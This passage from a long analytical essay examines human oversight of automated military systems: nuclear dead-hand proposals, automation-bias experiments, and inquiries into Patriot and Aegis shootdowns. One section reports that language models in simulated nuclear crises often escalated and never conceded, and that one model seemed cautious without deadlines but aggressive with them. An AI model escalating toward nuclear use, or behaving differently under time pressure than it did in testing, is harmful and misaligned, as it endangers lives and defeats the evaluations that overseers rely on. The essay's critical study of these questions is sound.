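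Yarynich defended Perimeter as protection against haste. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died. Lowther and McGiffin likewise say the system gave Soviet leaders a chance to "ride out a first strike". This is a serious defence, because the sunlight on clouds that could fool a satellite could not produce the shock and radiation of a nuclear explosion.

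However, Perimeter's benefit comes mainly from waiting for explosions and being able to retaliate afterwards, and a country can get both from submarines and a clear plan for replacing dead leaders. A nuclear accident or a single terrorist bomb that cut communications with the General Staff might also satisfy Perimeter's conditions by mistake. The officers in the bunker would then have to judge whether a war had begun without being able to reach the people best able to tell them. The argument for Perimeter supports having a secure ability to retaliate after an attack, but not a machine that fires on a warning.

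#### An American automatic response

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to particular attacks, and that an AI system then detect an attack, choose from the approved responses and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, which they saw as closer to an automatic switch, this system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

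They also considered three alternatives:

- The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways.
- It could improve intelligence about an adversary's preparations and strike before the adversary launched.
- It could place fast or hard-to-detect weapons near its rivals, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate.

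Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged drawbacks in every option, including their own. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", and their main concern was that Washington address the loss of time, by whatever means. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue".

The War on the Rocks follow-up, written five years after the first proposal, describes the design in more detail. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so, in the hope of deterring an attack. Survey experiments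 by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), offer some support for this, suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms of different designs to agree before an assessment went forward, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. They compare them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. They would also keep the two-sensor rule as a model for avoiding a single point of failure.

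Different algorithms can catch one another's programming errors, but they offer much less protection if they all receive the same false data, as NORAD's displays did in 1979. In the crisis column of the table, the chance that an attack is real is 90% if the errors are independent and 16% if they are shared. Nobody can measure that independence well for an event that has never happened. Lowther and McGiffin themselves note that a program can learn Go by playing repeatedly, while nuclear conflict offers no such practice. When the algorithms disagreed, the hardest cases would go to a person who had even less time than before.

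A president who chooses responses in peacetime keeps some authority. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised the original plan as giving AI control over the launch button, which leaves out the president's earlier choices. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. In automatic mode, though, the system would still determine whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled, the questions at issue in every false alarm. A response chosen in peacetime also could not take account of a call from the adversary's leader, while the missiles were in flight, saying the launch was an accident.

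If speed is the problem, the first of their alternatives addresses it more directly. It would require radically changing a modernisation plan that they estimate would cost $494 billion over ten years, and Americans would have to accept that many of them might die before the country responded. That is a terrible prospect, but firing on warning would not stop the incoming warheads.

### Can control come before deployment?

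The philosopher Nathan Wood, who writes about conventional weapons, makes a more careful argument for acting without a monitor. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful human control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop once it is deployed. He thinks some campaigners define control in a way that amounts to "a ban in disguise". A rule that a person must control every attack would ban defences that must shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Taken literally, it might also ban shells that scatter several warheads.

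Wood argues that people control an autonomous weapon through the limits they set beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a large farm vehicle. Its operators can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are indoors. They can also restrict its range, its explosive power, how long it stays active and what kinds of object it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. If people choose the rules well, he argues, the weapon extends their will, much as an anti-tank mine or a long-range shell does.

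Wood is partly answering the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a controlled system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in its circumstances. He gives the example of an office thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. The owner forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming, and the room is too cold for her or him. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood says that it remains under the owner's control and that the owner is at fault.

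The example supports Wood's view of blame, but it is less convincing as an account of safety, because the colleague is cold either way. Control in Wood's sense identifies who is responsible for a mistake. Someone who wants a human monitor usually wants a person to have a chance to prevent the mistake, in this case by noticing the visitor and changing the setting.

For some conventional weapons, that chance may matter little. If an anti-tank weapon operates for an hour in an area its users have good reason to think is empty of civilians, a remote operator might add little except delay. Wood's conclusion is plausible in such cases. He explicitly assumes that users act in good faith, excludes systems that learn after deployment, and thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time.

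An automated nuclear response could not meet those last conditions. Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime conference is a policy loop in Wood's sense, but the rules it sets might have to last for a whole presidency and cover attacks from anywhere in the world. Unlike the commander of an anti-tank weapon, who can wait until the farmers have gone home, a president cannot restrict nuclear warning to times when nothing unexpected will happen.

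### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Lowther and McGiffin want limited AI tools and say they oppose using a general artificial intelligence. Large language models, however, can read reports, interpret an adversary's behaviour and recommend a response. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers to test how they behaved. He does not propose giving such models launch authority, but he is concerned that armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support.

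The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played every other model six times and itself once. One state had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other had larger conventional forces. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

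Payne also simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the more extreme action but did not learn that it was accidental.

At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and at least one reached the level of threatening strategic strikes in 76%. The next table gives the results for each model, counting both sides when a model played itself.

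| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two simulated accidents) |

Payne counted any action ranked at or above limited nuclear use, and two of the higher-ranked options are threats against cities rather than strikes. The 95% figure may therefore include games in which a model threatened a nuclear attack without carrying one out. All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule raised a final warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes to the maximum level.

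No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action they took, in 6.9% of choices, was to return their forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between settings. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without an explicit deadline and lost every such game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Its median peak on Payne's scale, which runs to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

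The game's rules explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A model could even win with a nuclear strike, whereas real nuclear powers keep submarines at sea to prevent an attacker from winning that way. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. Models in the "first strike" scenario were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and models in another scenario were told that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

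Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the stories, because the games with deadlines used different stories from the games without them. He also cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

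The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. The more useful finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved much less cautiously in games with deadlines than in open-ended ones. An armed force that had observed it only in the open-ended games might have mistaken it for a cautious adviser. Leaders are most likely to want fast advice when a deadline is close, so tests without time pressure could miss the behaviour that matters most.

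The study is less informative about whether a machine should judge a missile warning. In the first-strike scenario, each model was told in its prompt that its intelligence agencies had high confidence in an imminent attack. The game never tested whether a model would recognise a false report, which was the judgement Petrov had to make.

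## When do people wrongly trust or distrust a machine's advice?

A person who checks a machine's output can trust it too much, which is called automation bias, or too little, which is called algorithm aversion. The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) observes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical writers often assume the person will approve the output with little scrutiny. Psychologists have good reasons to expect this in some jobs, but the few experiments with cadets, officers and soldiers have found more reluctance to rely on the machine than the assumption predicts.

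### How much trust is right?

How much a person should trust a machine depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose an officer sorts aircraft into friendly and enemy correctly 80% of the time, a computer does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the computer will be right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the officer in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, the computer will be right about 69% of the time (18 ÷ 26).

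An officer with no other information should accept the computer's answer whenever the two disagree, even though it will be wrong in nearly a third of those cases. One bad outcome is therefore poor evidence of automation bias. If the computer were right only half the time overall, it would be right in 20% of disagreements, and the officer should ignore it.

This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. Someone who might kill a friendly pilot by accepting a wrong answer should want better odds than 69% before firing. Officers also rarely know either accuracy figure for the conditions they face that day.

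### Long hours with a reliable machine

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave an early explanation of why people supervise machines badly in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers do not know how to automate. Operators must also watch for the machine's failures and may have to take over when it fails.

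Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings is one traditional way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

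Operators who have seen a system work for months check it less, because they have learned that checking almost never reveals a fault. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose a system is wrong 10 times in 100 and its operator catches 80% of the errors, so 2 get through. A better system is wrong once in 100, but its operator has stopped paying attention and catches only 10% of the errors, so 0.9 get through on average. The better system is still safer, but its operator adds almost no protection. An institution that relied on human review to catch the remaining errors would overestimate how well it was protected.

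Experienced operators who only monitor a process also gradually lose their skills. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

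Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who has to act sooner must do so with minimal information. A president woken by a missile warning lacks the picture that an officer on duty at a warning centre may already have.

Bainbridge thought nobody could monitor a computer that engineers had installed because it could decide faster and weigh more factors than a person. The monitor cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only ask whether they seem acceptable, using the same human judgement that the engineers considered inadequate.

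She also gave examples of people who did not defer to machines. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. In an experiment she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Errors of omission and commission

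Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who dismissed other evidence of a real attack because the screens were blank would make this error. An error of commission is acting on an alert or recommendation that is wrong, as an officer would have done in November 1979 by believing NORAD's screens and reporting a real attack. The false alarms described earlier tested officers only for errors of commission.

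The distinction is less clear for Patriot in its automatic mode, where an operator can accept the computer's mistake by doing nothing. Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their computer's correct identification.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how members of the public use advice on a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten rounds. In each, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or entirely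 obscured.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The survey said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was correct. It was wrong in half of the advice conditions, so an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training" was no more accurate than one without it.

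Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was fully trained, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst.

The researchers measured participants' background in AI with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their main finding was that the chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI rose and then fell as background increased. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% at the top of the index. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

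This pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weakest for experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions completely right, so there is little data on how real experts behave. Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show bias, since the new answer may be correct. A separate analysis addresses this better by measuring how often switches after AI advice were correct. Among people who had done poorly during practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

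Participants also took account of their own ability. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those who got every round right did so 18% of the time. This is sensible, because a person who is usually right has less to gain from advice. Describing the algorithm as well tested made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, so an armed force might not win over sceptical operators by announcing good test results.

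### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Their main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

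| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for how often people followed wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), but the AI gave wrong advice in only about half of those trials. They therefore followed it in 20 of about 258 trials in which it was wrong, or about 8%. The public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), which by the same calculation is about 18% of the trials in which the AI was wrong.

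The regression used only trials with wrong advice. It adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, which made little difference to the estimated rates. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about one time in twelve, and the public did so a little less than one time in five.

Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less convinced that it was more accurate than people.

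#### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression offers little direct support for the AI part of that explanation, since being a cadet predicted fewer errors but AI background did not. But they tested for a straight-line effect, so they could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found.

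The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Practice scores did not predict errors in the regression, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

#### Did people really reject correct advice?

The figures of 44% and 45% probably exaggerate how often both groups distrusted a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answers to match it, so anyone whose first answer was already correct was not counted as following it.

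The researchers say they limited this analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a 4-in-9 chance of AI advice, about 524 trials should have included AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 they analysed. If the advice was correct in about 258 of those, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many of those cadets had already given the correct answer.

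Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who kept a wrong answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the algorithm. A cadet who got four of five practice rounds right has some reason to stick with a first impression, whoever disagrees. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which also suggests general confidence more than a dislike of machines.

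#### From cadets to operators

The experiment is good evidence that some future officers can resist wrong advice on a short, simple task. It is weaker evidence about operators in combat, because the participants were cadets and a wrong answer had no consequences. The researchers compared the cadets with members of the public surveyed three years earlier, in 2022, and public exposure to AI tools grew in between. They argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology.

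The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. No commander told them to trust the machine, either. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. People would then make the same mistakes without being individually biased.

### What officers and soldiers do

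In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied more senior people, surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge several descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature separately. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army used in a large war, then rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

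The officers' trust averaged 0.68 when people and the AI shared control, but 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. They also trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones. Trust rose to 0.70 at the highest level of precision and fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. International regulation increased trust, but whether an adversary had adopted the technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

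These answers are evidence against the idea that officers trust machines uncritically. However, the survey recorded only stated attitudes, and people who say they distrust a system might still follow it when busy. The descriptions also told the officers how many civilians had died and how many soldiers the technology had saved, which someone deciding whether to strike cannot know in advance. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

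*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to actual targeting work. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike risked high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

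Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is evidence against the claim that military personnel automatically prefer a machine's judgement to a person's, but it does not show that they review either one carefully. Suppose reviewers approved 90% of the targets recommended by human analysts and 80% of those recommended by software, without properly examining any of them. The comparison would still show aversion to the software. To tell whether people trust a system too much or too little, researchers must compare people's decisions with the system's accuracy.

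The effect of extra information is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which would be an improvement. But greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely.

People may also pay little attention to the software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, describes simulated battlefield experiments that researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran in 2024. Participants decided whether to shoot, and the researchers were studying "vision AI", which detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. The researchers note that optimists and pessimists both assume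 that personnel will take account of such tools, and say their experiments give reason to question this. If people ignored a tool, it would not create automation bias, but it would not help them either.

### Do people simply defer to machines?

The experiments are enough to reject the claim that, as a general rule, reviewers rubber-stamp a machine's advice. Cadets usually resisted wrong advice, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software recommended it than when a human analyst did. Anyone who claims that reviewers in a particular unit are rubber stamps therefore needs evidence about that unit, such as how long its reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject a recommendation that later proves wrong.

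However, the aircraft experiments did not reproduce the conditions in which Bainbridge expected people to stop checking. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, short of the half hour after which attention fades. Participants received advice in most rounds, and about half of it was wrong, so they could not become complacent as someone might after watching a system work correctly for months.

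Those conditions also differ between military jobs. A nuclear warning officer may wait years for a serious alarm, so the main risks are fading attention and a habit of assuming every alarm is false. Someone who reviews targets may see recommendations all day from a system that their commanders chose and want them to use. If that person approves nearly everything, the cause could be automation bias, the workload or the orders. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes with an experiment that tests people one at a time, with no commander and no backlog.

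## What do accidental shootdowns show about supervising air defences?

Inquiries into accidental shootdowns cover much of what the laboratory experiments left out, including commanders, standing orders, stress and a real war. In the five cases examined here, from 1988 to 2024, air-defence crews shot down three friendly military jets and two airliners. Some crews accepted a machine's mistake, while others made a mistake their equipment could have corrected.

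### The Tornado, March 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was one of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait and was descending through 17,938 feet.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system began to track the Tornado. The crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight towards them. The crew checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and fired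 in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the aircraft happened to fit them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF should have revealed the error. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. The board counted this omission as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from sending either code.

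The crew were also still waiting for their communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise generic threats, but little about Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the crew's own radar was its likely target.

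US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot but listed seven other contributory factors. The board's broader explanation is more convincing. Procedures existed for aircraft returning without IFF, but the airmen did not know that theirs had failed, and the planners had not considered the Patriot batteries when setting their route.

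### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries could stay in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, but their launchers would be on standby, so nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready.

On 2 April this arrangement failed in four steps:

1. Electromagnetic interference led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
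2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. He only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile, a PAC-3 designed to destroy its target by hitting it, switched on its own seeker and looked for a ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

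Hawley gives no times for these steps. He says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He also doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The standby rule did not cause the accident, because a battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would probably have fired at the false track anyway. The rule gave the director a chance to prevent the launch, but he gave the order that caused it without realising what it would do. The commanders' requirement that a person act before any shot increased human control on paper, but the same order could mean "prepare" or "fire", depending on a setting the director did not have in mind.

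### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight of the engagements as clear successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Anyone who proposes slowing Patriot down should weigh this record.

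But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the system and its crews had handled 99.99% of those flights correctly, they would still have fired at about four friendly aircraft, nearly a third of what would have been 13 targets. They actually fired at two friendly aircraft among 11 targets, or 18%. Nuclear warning has the same base-rate problem, but here the false alarms came from real, crewed aircraft.

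The panel blamed three shortcomings. Mode 4 IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data did not pass reliably between Patriot and other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

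Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had nevertheless put less experienced people in its crews and given them less training. Its board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in that training. After the shootdowns, a general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment.

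The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and included similar incidents in its training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were still too short and that routine reassignments moved people to other posts before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### What Aegis displayed on USS Vincennes

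The official investigation of the Vincennes shootdown does not support the statement by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis, the ship's combat system, "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner". The case is nonetheless known as the opposite failure, in which people overruled a machine that was right.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and just over seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. All 290 people aboard died.

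The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, wrote in his endorsement that the ship's Aegis system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system gathered accurate data from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner.

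| | What the recorded data showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | Not something Aegis could determine | An F-14 fighter |
| IFF | Mode III, with the code that the airport tower had assigned | A Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly near the end |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor | Off its route and moving to attack |

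The Mode II code appeared only briefly, and the airliner was not transmitting it. An operator had set the IFF equipment to interrogate the area around the airport and had to move that setting by hand to follow the aircraft, so the code may have come from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into Aegis. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the label.

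Captain Rogers got correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a sailor began to report, eventually yelling, that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the read-out in front of him. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his adviser. The large screens the senior officers shared could not display altitude in real time.

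Rogers had not rushed to fire. He had planned to engage at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Warnings on military and civil distress frequencies went unanswered. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

Senior officers disagreed about how much that report mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The timing is consistent with Crist's view but doesn't prove it, because the aircraft was also getting too close for Rogers to wait much longer.

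The investigation is more trustworthy about the data than about blame. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, which might be expected from a senior officer of the navy that had fired, but the tapes contradicted the American crew's account.

#### The missing arrow

Crist accepted the suggestion of the investigation's medical experts that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack is coming may misread or ignore evidence that does not fit. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) places more of the blame on the people who designed and bought Aegis.

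In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left this out, so operators had to work out the change between altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had some good objections, including limited screen space and the risk of giving operators too much information.

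Jaffe told Ding that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. Congress's auditors also found that crews in the tests could work out roughly when and from where a simulated threat would appear, partly because aircraft left the area before a test began. The tests were therefore little evidence of whether a tired crew could identify an unexpected contact during a gun battle.

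Crowe's recommendation after the disaster that the Navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens supports Ding's explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. An indicator on the adviser's own console might have made no difference, because he did not look at that console, but it would have been harder to miss on a screen that everyone was watching.

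Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the machine made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew misread some of the machine's data, did not look at the rest, and entered their own label, which could make a guess look like a fact.

### Flight 752 and a launcher pointing the wrong way

Human judgement also played the larger part in the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down the airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

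Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had recently moved and that its crew had not realigned the system with north. The directions it displayed were wrong by 107 degrees, so an aircraft leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching from elsewhere. The operator judged it a threat and tried to contact his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission.

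Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada and Ukraine both criticised its account as incomplete. In 2021 a Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to the attack, including their decision to leave the airspace open. If the Iranian account is right, the display was wrong because people had set it up incorrectly. The requirement for permission also did not protect the airliner, because the operator could physically fire without permission.

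### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years after the Vincennes disaster, another American cruiser with Aegis, USS Gettysburg, fired at two friendly jets. It was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier group had arrived only seven days earlier and had first attacked the Houthis in Yemen a few hours before the shooting, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected.

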